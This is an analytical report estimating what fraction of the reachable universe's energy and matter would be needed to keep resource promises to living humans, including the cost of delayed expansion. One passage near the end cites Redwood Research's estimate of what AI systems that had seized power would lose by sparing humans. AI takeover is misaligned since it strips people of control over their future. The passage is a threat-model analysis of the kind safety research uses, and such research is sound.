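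Most of the energy in the sphere is out of reach for other reasons. The total is around 10^53 kilograms, or 10^70 joules, and 69 percent of it is dark energy, which no known method can use. Of the matter, 98 percent is either dark matter, which hardly interacts with anything, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. The remaining 2 percent of the matter is about 6 × 10^50 kilograms.

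The upper end of Ord's star count is too high. He puts the average star at half the mass of the Sun, so 10^23 stars would have a mass of 10^53 kilograms, as much as everything in the sphere, including dark energy. The estimates below use the lower end, 10^21 stars, whose mass of 10^51 kilograms is within a factor of two of the 2 percent.

Using black holes instead of starlight raises the total by a factor of about 60. Converting all the mass of the stars would raise it by a factor of 1,000 or more, and also using dark matter and thin gas would add roughly another factor of 50. Going from probes that coast at half the speed of light to the light-speed limit multiplies the reachable volume by 68.

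A civilization that mostly wanted computation could do more of it with the same energy by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could, in principle, do a trillion times as much computing. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that advanced civilizations might be dormant for this reason, though Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have disputed the argument. Waiting doesn't change the number of joules, so it doesn't affect the resource share, though it may affect how much value a joule can produce.

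### Other civilizations

All these totals assume that there are no other civilizations. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that no other civilization will have colonized significant parts of it first.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) models competing civilizations, which it calls "grabby". In the model, they appear at random places and times, expand at a constant speed and stop where they meet each other. The model explains why humans appeared so early in the history of a universe whose small stars will last for trillions of years. Grabby civilizations eventually fill all the space, so a species can evolve and see an empty sky only before they arrive. If the model is right, Earth's descendants will run into other civilizations' territory in every direction, probably long before they reach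 the event horizon.

The effect on the total depends on how far away the borders are. If neighbours started at about the same time as Earth's civilization, travelled just as fast and lived two billion light years away in every direction, the borders would be about one billion light years out. The sphere inside them would have about 1/4,500 of the volume reachable at light speed and contain about four million galaxies. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) describes the reward for an expanding civilization as control of perhaps thousands of superclusters. At Bostrom's 10^13 stars each, that is 10^16 stars or somewhat more, roughly a tenth of the number in four million galaxies.

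We see no clear signs of other civilizations, which seems to count against nearby competitors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth by now from 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed could have reached it from 388 million. No probes seem to have arrived. A survey called G-HAT also searched infrared data from the WISE satellite for galaxies where large-scale industry had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases.

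But this evidence is weaker than it looks. If grabby civilizations prevent new ones from evolving in the space they take, every young species will be in a region that grabby civilizations haven't reached, however common they are elsewhere. Ord also shows that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light first becomes visible when it has already covered half the distance to the observer, and one moving at nearly light speed appears just before it arrives. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that the infrared survey cannot rule out machines that expand without emitting much waste heat.

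Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours theories on which more observers like oneself exist. Under this rule, if expansion at a middling to high fraction of light speed is practical, life eventually fills most of the universe. In Olson's formula, the fraction that stays untouched shrinks exponentially with the product of the rate at which expanding civilizations appear and the cube of their speed. Philosophers disagree about the rule, and someone who rejects it has less reason to expect a crowded universe.

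Olson (2016) concludes in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that almost any plausible detection of another expanding civilization would limit the observer's own expansion, even if the other civilization were extremely far away. Faster probes would help only up to a point, presumably because the competitor would have them too and has a head start.

### Slow ships and single clusters

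A civilization might also fail to leave its galaxy. Escaping the Milky Way from Earth's position requires a speed of about 0.2 percent of light speed. Ord points out that below about 2 percent of light speed, a civilization's reach depends heavily on which galaxies are nearby, because matter at that scale is too unevenly spread to estimate the reach from averages.

Settling a single galaxy takes far less. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) modelled civilizations that wait for another star to drift close before crossing to it. If about half of 100 billion stars were suitable, some 1,000 waves of settlement, one every 2.2 million years, would cover them in about two billion years. No crossing would need to exceed 0.8 light years, a fifth of the present distance to the Sun's nearest neighbour. One galaxy is therefore a reasonable low case, though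 a civilization that could not travel between stars would have only the Solar System.

*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (Loeb, 2018) considers a civilization that moves to a cluster of galaxies instead of spreading. Clusters are the largest reservoirs of matter that gravity will hold together, each holding about as much as a thousand Milky Ways. The nearest, Virgo, is about 50 million light years away. Loeb calculates that reaching a cluster 100 million light years away in a time equal to the universe's present age takes more than one percent of light speed, over a hundred times faster than any chemical rocket so far. The cluster's dwarf stars could keep the settlers warm for up to ten trillion years.

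A thousand Milky Ways would give about 4 × 10^40 watts, a millionth of the light-speed total. This limits the power available to a civilization that wants to stay together after cosmic expansion has cut the groups of galaxies off from each other, in about 150 billion years. Such a civilization could bring some matter home before then, but Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect most of the matter in the colonizable universe to be lost. Ord calculates that only the roughly two billion galaxies within half the light-speed radius are close enough to reach and return from. Settlers who accept losing contact with each other can go as far as their probes can travel.

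### Three totals

The low estimate counts only the Milky Way. The middle estimate uses Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, which coast at half the speed of light and can reach 1.5 percent of the volume reachable at light speed. The high estimate counts all of Ord's sphere, which is slightly more than any actual probe could reach.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radius | One galaxy | 4.0 billion light years | 16.5 billion light years |
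| Stars | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 10^21 |
| Power from starlight | 4 × 10^37 W | 6 × 10^44 W | 4 × 10^46 W |
| Mass of the stars | 2.5 × 10^38 tonnes | 1.5 × 10^46 tonnes | 10^48 tonnes |
| Total starlight, at most | 2 × 10^55 J | 1.3 × 10^63 J | 9 × 10^64 J |
| Energy through black holes | 1.3 × 10^57 J | 8 × 10^64 J | 5 × 10^66 J |

The masses are based on an assumed average of half the Sun's mass per star, and the last two rows give the energy from converting 0.1 percent and 5.7 percent of that mass. Bostrom's estimate of 6 × 10^18 stars is within a factor of three of the middle estimate. The cases with competitors a couple of billion light years away, or with a retreat to one cluster, fall between the low and middle estimates.

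The low and high estimates are separate scenarios, not the ends of a confidence interval, because nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities to intergalactic travel or to competitors. If the promise includes shielded habitats, the usable mass is about 100 times smaller than the table shows, because stars are almost entirely hydrogen and helium, and only about 1% of their mass is the heavier material that makes up rock and metal.

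## Working out the fraction for different promises

Everyone alive today, living at the lavish standard, would use 8.3 × 10^15 watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so they would use 2.2 × 10^-11 of its output, or about one part in 45 billion. That much power is about 4 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The table repeats the division for twelve promises, using three totals for the cosmic endowment: the Milky Way (low), the region that probes coasting at half the speed of light could reach (middle), and everything light could reach (high). The fractions are this report's own calculations from published inputs, rounded to one significant figure. Rows in watts show the power needed as a fraction of starlight, and rows in tonnes show the matter needed as a fraction of the rock and metal in the stars, which is about 1 percent of the stars' mass.

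| Promise to 8.3 billion people | Amount reserved | Share of the Milky Way | Share of the middle total | Share of the high total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The body's energy alone | 8.3 × 10^11 W | 2 × 10^-26 | 10^-33 | 2 × 10^-35 |
| Decent living | 4.0 × 10^12 W | 10^-25 | 7 × 10^-33 | 10^-34 |
| American energy use | 7.5 × 10^13 W | 2 × 10^-24 | 10^-31 | 2 × 10^-33 |
| Space habitat with sunlit farms | 2.8 × 10^14 W | 7 × 10^-24 | 5 × 10^-31 | 7 × 10^-33 |
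| Lavish standard, power | 8.3 × 10^15 W | 2 × 10^-22 | 10^-29 | 2 × 10^-31 |
| Lavish standard, matter | 8.3 × 10^12 t | 3 × 10^-24 | 6 × 10^-32 | 8 × 10^-34 |
| A private hectare in a habitat | 1.3 × 10^15 t | 5 × 10^-22 | 9 × 10^-30 | 10^-31 |
| Earth left as it is | 6 × 10^21 t | 2 × 10^-15 | 4 × 10^-23 | 6 × 10^-25 |
| All the Sun's light | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 10^-11 | 6 × 10^-19 | 10^-20 |
| A planet of Earth's mass each | 5 × 10^31 t | 2 × 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-15 |
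| A Sun-like star each | 3.2 × 10^36 W | 8 percent | 5 × 10^-9 | 8 × 10^-11 |
| A galaxy like the Milky Way each | 3.3 × 10^47 W | 8.3 billion times too much | 550 times too much | 8 times too much |

For the middle total, the lavish standard takes 1.4 × 10^-29 of the starlight. The same fraction of Earth's mass is about 80 milligrams, the mass of three or four grains of rice.

A cruder method gives nearly the same answer. It treats every reachable star as being as bright as the Sun and uses Bostrom's counts of 6 × 10^18 stars for probes at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99 percent. The share of the light needed at the lower and higher speeds is then 4 × 10^-30 and 10^-31 for the lavish standard, 2 × 10^-19 and 5 × 10^-21 for the whole Solar System, and 10^-9 and 4 × 10^-11 for a star each. Typical stars are much dimmer than the Sun, so these shares are a little too small.

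For the middle total, the 0.01 percent that Shulman and Bostrom would leave to humans comes to the light of about 19,000 Suns per person. That is about 7 × 10^24 times what the lavish standard needs.

A similar calculation works for the world economy before anyone settles another star. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculated how large world output would have to be for 5 percent of it to pay every person $40,000 a year. They got about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times world output in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries. Reaching that level takes about six doublings, and each further doubling halves the share needed, provided the number of recipients stays the same.

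Dividing space in proportion to wealth would be far less equal. *If the stars were given out today* divides the stars this way, using a figure of about $450 trillion for the world's private wealth. Each $4,500 would bring one star in the Milky Way. People worth less than $10,000, about 40 percent of humanity, would average a sixth of a star each, enough for more than 10^19 people at the lavish standard. The starlight allotted to a ten-millionth of a dollar would support everyone alive at that standard. But a person with no wealth would get nothing, however little it would take to include them.

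### A star or a galaxy for everyone

Giving every living person a star would take 8.3 billion stars, about 3 percent of those in the Milky Way. (The 8 percent in the table assumes everyone gets a star as bright as the Sun.) For a civilization that can reach other galaxies, 8.3 billion stars is a trivial number. A civilization confined to the Milky Way could give everyone about 30 stars and would then have none left for anything else.

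Giving every living person a galaxy would take more than a small share of the cosmic endowment. The idea is less fanciful than it sounds, because in the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, some people end up buying other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to that outcome.

Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach at the speed of light, so giving every living person a galaxy would take about 40 percent of them. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99 percent of light speed and left to coast could reach 4.1 billion, so the promise would take twice as many galaxies as the probes could reach. It would take 11 times as many as they could reach at 80 percent of light speed, and 72 times as many at 50 percent.

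Part of that jump arises because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies. At Ord's density, which includes fainter ones, probes launched at 99 percent of light speed could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and keeping the promise would require about 80 percent of them. Some people would then receive a dwarf galaxy with a tiny fraction of the Milky Way's stars.

Giving everyone a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way is impossible even at the speed of light, because all the galaxies within reach together shine only about a billion times as brightly as the Milky Way. The shortfall is smaller when measured in stars instead of light. Dividing Ord's 10^21 stars equally gives each person 120 billion, about half the number in the Milky Way. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass at about 2 × 10^21, which would give each person roughly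 one Milky Way's worth but leave nothing for anybody born later.

### How long the promise lasts

The fractions in the table compare rates of energy use, so they don't show how much energy a long promise would take in total. Providing every living person with one megawatt for ten billion years would take 2.6 × 10^33 joules. A machine that could turn mass completely into energy would need about 3 × 10^16 kilograms to supply this, which is the mass of a rock 26 kilometres across and about 10^-14 of the mass of the Sun.

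Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Feeding matter to black holes releases 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, so keeping the promise that way would take 5 × 10^17 kilograms. Stars release less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, so keeping it with starlight would take at least 3 × 10^19 kilograms of stars, about 10^-11 of the Sun's mass.

Supplying one person with a megawatt for ten billion years takes 3,500 tonnes of matter converted entirely to energy, 61,000 tonnes fed to a black hole, or 3.5 million tonnes of matter in a star. In each case the fuel weighs more than the person's 1,000-tonne home. Even so, keeping this promise to every living person would take only about 2 × 10^-30 of the starlight in the middle total.

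Counting lives gives a larger share than counting energy. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars could support something like 10^35 biological human lives. If each lasts a century, 8.3 billion people living for ten billion years would take up 8 × 10^-18 of the total. This is twelve orders of magnitude above the energy share because 10^35 biological lives would leave nearly all the starlight unused.

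A promise with no end date can't be kept at constant power, because an endless life would need infinite energy and the endowment is finite. If a civilization could feed all the stars of the middle total to black holes, the lavish standard would exhaust them in about 3 × 10^41 years. A millionth of that energy would last 3 × 10^35 years, so a negligible share of the endowment could support a promise for an extremely long time, but it would still need a final date or a falling allowance.

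*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* gives lifespan as the main reason to care about who owns what. It argues that a mansion soon has as many rooms as anyone wants, but that the years a person can live grow almost in proportion to the resources they hold. Someone with a thousand galaxies would therefore live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

This argument doesn't increase the resources needed for any fixed lifespan, but it shows that some promises don't require a fixed amount. For example, a promise that no living person will die sooner than the richest person for lack of resources requires more as the richest person's holdings grow. If 8.3 billion people own the entire endowment between them, keeping that promise requires dividing it equally. The small fractions in the table won't reassure anyone who thinks a flourishing life requires being no worse off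 than others.

### Descendants

So far the number of recipients has stayed at 8.3 billion. If their descendants also qualify and the population grows by a constant percentage each year, the years until the promise uses all the available power are:

years = ln(power available ÷ power used today) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The Sun's output is 4.6 × 10^10 times what existing humans would use at the lavish standard, and the logarithm of that number is 24.5. At 1 percent growth a year, the denominator is 0.00995, so the Sun's output would be enough for about 2,500 years.

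A larger endowment doesn't postpone the shortage by much. The Milky Way gives off a hundred billion times as much light as the Sun, but using all of it would add only another 2,500 years. The middle total would last about 6,700 years altogether, and the high total about 7,100. The shortage would come sooner than this, because no civilization could collect the light in time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so after 5,000 years the fastest possible ships would have reached only a small part of it. The volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so exponential growth eventually overtakes it.

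Even cutting everyone from one megawatt to the 100 watts a body uses would delay the shortage of sunlight by only about 930 years.

The fraction depends heavily on whether population growth compounds. Suppose nobody dies, every couple has exactly two children, and a generation takes 30 years. Every generation is then the same size, so the population grows by 8.3 billion every 30 years. After ten billion years there would be 2.8 × 10^18 people, and at the lavish standard they would use 0.7 percent of the Sun's output. If couples averaged 2.02 children instead, the population would be using all of it within about 60,000 years.

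A civilization could therefore include descendants for as long as the Sun shines, but only under a rule that stops their numbers from compounding. For example, each person could pass on a single new entitlement. Parents could still have more children, supporting them from their own share.

### Copies and equal income

Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans, and Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building hardware for them as long as a mind's work pays for it. Each new mind would compete for the same jobs, so wages would fall until they just covered the cost of running a machine. Those wages may be too low to keep a human alive, so humans would depend on a basic income. If digital minds received the same basic income as humans, the amount each received would shrink as digital minds multiplied.

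Suppose the lavish reservation of 8.3 × 10^15 watts is divided equally among all humans and digital minds. When there are 10,000 digital minds for each human, each share has fallen from a megawatt to about 100 watts, which is what a human body uses and leaves nothing for growing food. Starting from one digital mind per human, reaching that ratio takes about 13 doublings of the digital population. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy might double every year or even every month after machines reach human-level intelligence. If digital minds multiplied at that pace, the shares would become too small to support a human in about 13 years, or 13 months.

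A bigger fund doesn't protect humans if it is split equally among a population that can keep growing. Suppose digital minds ran on 20 watts, like a brain, and multiplied until all the Sun's light was just enough to power them. An equal split would give every mind 20 watts, and humans, who need about 100, would starve. The same would happen if the digital minds multiplied to use the light of a whole galaxy. Giving each living person 100 watts would take only about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output.

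Equalizing benefits instead of payments would not help humans either, because the sum that gives a human one more day could give a digital mind another year. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this outcome seems to require favouring humans over digital minds with an equal claim and greater need, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. Similar limits on humans would infringe reproductive liberty.

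*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) offers a way out of the first problem. It argues that a ban on discrimination doesn't oblige a state to pay everyone the same amount. Many countries pay disability benefits to only some citizens, and few people call that unfair to the rest. If a human needs more than a digital mind to survive, paying the human more may be equally acceptable.

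This seems right about fairness, and Shulman and Bostrom come close to saying so. They compare humans in such a world to minorities whom society supports at high cost, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Allocating energy by need does little to stop the fund running out, though. At 100 watts for a human and 20 for a digital mind, the same reservation can support about 50,000 digital minds per human, compared with 10,000 under equal shares. But a population that keeps doubling grows fivefold in a little over two doublings. After that, the fund can't support everyone, and need alone doesn't determine who is left out.

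The same post raises a more basic doubt about whether digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive at all. Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on the expectation that computer hardware will keep getting cheaper. If a digital mind instead needed 1,000 watts, the digital population would stop growing once equal payments fell to that level. That is still ten times what a human body uses, so humans would survive.

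The post's author also distinguishes being numerous from being efficient, and thinks the original paper blurs the two. Numbers alone could exhaust the fund, since even minds that each needed 100 watts, the same as a human, would use it up at about 10,000 per human.

Most remedies limit the number of claims. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to cover its needs, or issuing a limited number of permits to reproduce. The comments under *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* discuss people who clone themselves to collect more shares of space, and the post's author suggests treating a person and their clones as a single holder. Under that rule, someone with a one-megawatt allowance could divide it among 50,000 copies at 20 watts each, and nobody else would lose anything.

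The single-holder rule works best for exact copies. A commenter worried that people would instead create new beings and secretly shape them to share their aims. Because these beings would not be clones, a register might have trouble linking them to their creators. Denying them all support would also punish them for how they came into existence. A promise limited to existing humans can avoid part of this difficulty by fixing the list of claims on a set date and letting holders split their claims but not gain new ones. Beings who come into existence later would need some other arrangement.

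### Which inputs matter most

The next table ranks the inputs by how many orders of magnitude the share could change as each input moves between its plausible extremes. This ranking is also the report's own calculation.

| Input | Range | Effect on the share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who qualifies | Existing humans only, or every descendant and copy | No limit, up to the whole endowment |
| What each person receives | Lavish standard, or a Milky Way each | 32 orders |
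| Region settled | The Solar System, or everything light can reach | 20 orders |
| Duration, when comparing total energy | A century, or ten billion years | 8 orders |
| Everyday standard of living | The body's needs, or the lavish standard | 4 orders |
| Rival civilizations | None, or borders a billion light years away | Nearly 4 orders |
| Energy source, when comparing total energy | Starlight, or complete conversion of mass | 3 orders |
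| Probe speed | Coasting from half the speed of light, or the light-speed limit | 2 orders |
| Stars reachable at or near light speed | 2 × 10^20, or 2 × 10^21 | 1 order |
| Number of existing humans | 8.3 billion, or 10 billion | Less than a tenth of an order |

The choice between published estimates of the number of stars has little effect on the answer. Switching between Arbital's count, Ord's lower figure and the one in *A Map of the Universe* changes the share by a factor of five at most.

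The two inputs at the top of the table are decisions that whoever writes the promise can settle in advance. Most of the rest are facts about physics or engineering that nobody knows yet. With a closed list of recipients and a fixed allowance, the share stays tiny even if several of the unknowns turn out badly. If the civilization never leaves the Milky Way, gives everyone ten megawatts instead of one, and loses two thirds of the light it collects, it would reserve about 6 × 10^-21 of the galaxy's starlight.

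## Adding the cost of slower expansion

Shares such as 10^-29 include the energy and matter that people would use, but not what could have been built with them. The first factories in space will run on the nearest ore and sunlight, and their output will build the next factories. A civilization that withholds some of these early resources delays everything built from them, including the launch of the first probes. More galaxies move out of reach during the delay, so the civilization can lose far more than it withheld.

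### The delay formula

Suppose industrial capacity starts at K and doubles every T years, so that after t years it has reached K × 2^(t/T). If a promise withholds a fraction f of the starting resources, growth begins from (1 − f) × K instead. Everything then happens as before, only later, and the delay is the time it takes to grow from (1 − f) × K back up to K:

delay = T × log2(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Here log2 gives the number of doublings. If T is one year and f is 1 percent, industry has to grow by a factor of 1.0101 to catch up, which takes 0.0145 doublings, or 5.3 days. Withholding half delays expansion by exactly one doubling, or one year. The delay stays the same however long growth continues, so at 1 percent the first collector and the last probe are both 5.3 days late.

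That is true only if the resources are set aside once, at the start. Promising 1 percent of all new output would slow growth, stretching each doubling from one year to about 1.01 years. After 55 doublings, the civilization would be about 200 days behind. Promising a fixed amount would therefore delay expansion much less than promising a percentage.

The main unknown is how long a doubling takes. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, while farming societies took about a thousand. Automation might shorten this a great deal. *The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Damon Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and found roughly annual doubling if labour were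 free, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He gives this as his headline result in Forethought's July 2026 interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that such growth is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, and it's a reason to calculate with fifteen years as well as one.

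### Turning a delay into a share

The one part in five billion that Ord gives for a year's loss of reachable galaxies is a rounded figure. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the unrounded loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10^-10. (Dividing his three lost galaxies by 20 billion gives slightly less, because he rounded that total up from 17.5 billion.)

| Starting resources withheld | Delay, doubling every year | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Delay, doubling every 15 years | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
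| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 5.3 days | 3 × 10^-12 | 79 days | 4 × 10^-11 |
| 10 percent | 56 days | 3 × 10^-11 | 2.3 years | 4 × 10^-10 |
| 50 percent | 1 year | 2 × 10^-10 | 15 years | 3 × 10^-9 |
| 99 percent | 6.6 years | 10^-9 | 100 years | 2 × 10^-8 |

These losses are small, but they are far larger than what the promise uses directly. Reserving all the Sun's light uses about 10^-20 of the starlight within reach at light speed, and a delay of under two milliseconds loses the same share of galaxies. For a promise to leave the whole Earth as it is, the equivalent delay is about a tenth of a microsecond. If keeping the promise delays expansion by even a minute, nearly all of the total loss comes from the delay.

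Ord finds that the share lost per year is much the same for any constant travel speed between 2 and 100 percent of light speed, since slower probes lose less from a smaller total. Probes that coast from half the speed of light lose a slightly larger share. Each year they lose at most half a light year from a radius of 4.0 billion light years, or up to 4 × 10^-10 of their volume.

A civilization that never leaves the Milky Way loses starlight by waiting, but no galaxies. One year's starlight is 6 × 10^-11 of all the light the galaxy's stars will give off. If the civilization can get energy by feeding stars to black holes, that starlight is about 10^-12 of the energy it can use.

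### Lives per second

Bostrom measured the loss from delay in lives. His cautious rate is 10^13 biological lives per second, and his rate for simulated people is about 10^29. If resources double every year, withholding 1 percent of them at the start would lose 5 × 10^18 lives at the cautious rate, or more than half a billion for every person the promise covers, and 5 × 10^34 at the higher rate.

Someone who gives possible people as much weight as actual ones might therefore object to the promise, even though it would take only a tiny share of the cosmic endowment. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of expansion only by years or decades. He calculated that, for a standard utilitarian, cutting existential risk (the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential) by one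 percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ord's numbers justify even longer delays for the sake of safety, since the reachable volume takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent. He concedes that the absolute losses are beyond normal comprehension, with thousands of stars becoming unreachable every second, but in *The precipice* (2020) he denies that they call for a "grand strategy of haste". He argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. Because the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of speed, a third of that improvement would be enough.

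By the same arithmetic, if a promise to living people delayed expansion by a year, it would need to raise the probability of successful expansion by about two in ten billion to make up for the loss. It might easily do that by giving people less reason to fight over the future, though nobody has measured this effect.

But slower growth might also keep humanity in a dangerous period for longer. If the risk of a permanent catastrophe is even one in a million per year until people have settled beyond Earth, a one-year delay adds more than 5,000 times as much expected loss as the galaxies that become unreachable in that year. So whether the promise causes a net gain or loss depends almost entirely on how it changes the risk of catastrophe.

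Bostrom treated the view that only existing humans matter as a separate case. People who hold it have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against deaths from old age, because a safe future that arrives late doesn't help those who have already died. This is awkward for a promise to people alive now, because providing for them earlier slows growth more. The lavish standard takes 8.3 × 10^15 watts, about 400 times the world's present energy use, so no civilization could supply it on the first day. If capacity started at present use and doubled every year, supplying the full amount after ten years would take 39 percent of capacity and delay later growth by about eight months. After fifteen years it would take 1.2 percent and delay growth by six days.

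Waiting the extra five years saves the civilization about 10^-10 of its galaxies, but some of the people it made the promise to would die in that time. Providing a smaller amount early avoids much of this problem. Food, housing and medicine for everyone take a few kilowatts per person, which is close to what the world already uses per person.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg planned how to dismantle Mercury in enough detail to show where a reservation might interfere. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Sunlight there is about seven times as strong as at Earth's distance, so the array receives roughly 9 gigawatts and delivers 3. Machines use a tenth of this to throw rock and metal into space. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough to lift about 34 kilograms a second. The rest goes to processing or is wasted.

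Half of the material becomes collectors, metal sheets that would average half a millimetre thick if they were solid iron. Making them and moving them into orbit takes five years. The first five years of mining yield nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors, which beam their power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. Each five-year cycle starts with hundreds of times more power than the one before, until the cycles merge into steady exponential growth. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm, a factor of 4 × 10^16, takes 55 doublings, or about one every seven months over the plan's 31 years.

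Most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years. Electromagnetic launchers powered by the swarm then send off the probes. On arrival, each probe builds a new swarm and sends smaller craft to the other stars of its galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach nearly every star.

The 31-year figure is probably too optimistic because Mercury would overheat, as the blogger thequantummilkman pointed out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. If the planet received the Sun's whole output as heat, its surface would settle at about 97,000 kelvin, while rock melts at around 2,000 and the toughest materials at about 4,000. The post estimates that the mining would reach its heat limit after about two decades and then take decades to millennia longer than planned. With the post's inputs, dismantling Mercury takes about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin and 850 years at 2,000.

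This is a strong objection to a full swarm but a weak one to the launch. A swarm one thousandth as large could power the paper's fusion fleet, which needs the most energy of its small-probe fleets, in about 250 days instead of six hours. Lifting a thousandth of Mercury takes about 1/600 of the energy needed to dismantle the whole planet, and Mercury's surface, held at 2,000 kelvin, could radiate away the heat in under a year and a half.

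### Whether the launch needs Earth

Only the first array and its machines have to come from Earth. The swarm uses less than 0.1 percent of the mass of the planets, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10^15 kilograms of uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope their fission rockets burn, but Mercury's supply of that isotope still outweighs the entire fission fleet.

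The starting array delivers about 1/7,000 of the power the world uses now, so people could keep practically all of Earth's industry for themselves without making the seed smaller. Doing so would still delay expansion if that industry could have made the seed bigger. On the very generous assumption that all of today's power supply could move to Mercury overnight, growth would start 7,000 times higher and skip nearly 13 doublings, saving about seven years. Keeping all of Earth's industry at home therefore delays expansion by at most about seven years, which would lose about 10^-9 of the reachable galaxies.

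Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a lower figure for a related question, how much AI systems that had taken power would lose by keeping humans alive. Redwood, an AI safety organization, judged that the largest loss would probably come from slower industrial expansion. It estimated that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the loss would probably be well under a billionth of long-run resources. Ord's rate supports the step from delay to loss, since a year's delay would lose a fifth of a billionth. The month is a judgement. If resources double every year, withholding 5.6 percent of the starting resources would cause a month's delay, and withholding half would cause a year's.

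A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would also block all sunlight to Earth. The collectors could avoid this by turning edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. At Mercury's distance, they would have to keep clear a patch about 860,000 kilometres wide, because the Sun is a disc and not a point. That is about 1/70,000 of the sphere the swarm covers. Giving up that fraction of the collecting area from the start would delay growth by about ten minutes if capacity doubled every year.

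### When the delay disappears

The fraction f in the formula refers only to resources that would otherwise have gone into growth. If industry starts from Mercury or the asteroids and the promise covers only Earth, f and the delay are both zero.

The promise could include Mercury too without stopping expansion. thequantummilkman suggests mining small asteroids first, because material escapes from them easily and they are spread out enough to shed heat. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1 percent of Mercury's. That is too little for the full swarm in the plan, but seven times what a swarm one thousandth as large would need. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* considers a swarm based around Mars instead, which could match the world's 2019 power consumption of 18.35 terawatts within fifty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's version would exceed that in a little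 over a decade, so a reservation that ruled out the inner planets might delay expansion by several decades. A forty-year delay would put about 7 × 10^-9 of the galaxies out of reach.

The delay also disappears if something else sets the departure date. If engineers need a century to design a probe that can survive the trip, a promise that slows mining by a month doesn't delay the launch, provided the mining still finishes before the design does.

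### Rivals and moratoria

A power that keeps the promise alone loses much more if it has competitors on Earth. Suppose two equally strong powers will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industrial capacity. If one withholds 1 percent of its starting resources and the other withholds nothing, the first ends up with 49.75 percent instead of 50. That loss, a quarter of one percent of everything reachable, is about a billion times the loss from leaving 5.3 days late. If it withholds half, it ends up with a third.

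The rival uses those resources, so they are not wasted, but the power deciding whether to keep the promise still loses them. Faster doubling doesn't reduce this loss, because the delay is shorter but loses just as many doublings. Binder argues that competition makes low-growth restraint unstable for this kind of reason. If both powers withhold the same fraction, the division stays equal and the only loss comes from the delay.

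Civilizations elsewhere in space have a weaker effect. Olson (2018) argues in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* that ambitious civilizations should all expand at nearly the same speed, because the resources needed to go faster rise steeply near some practical limit, which each would soon discover. If so, a latecomer can't catch up by building better ships. If Earth's probes leave a year late, the border where they meet a neighbour's probes moves toward Earth by half the distance they travel in a year. With borders a billion light years away in every direction and probes near light speed, the loss is about 1.5 × 10^-9 of the territory per year of delay. That is eight times Ord's rate but still negligible for any delay measured in months. Borders a million light years away would raise the yearly loss to about one part in 700,000.

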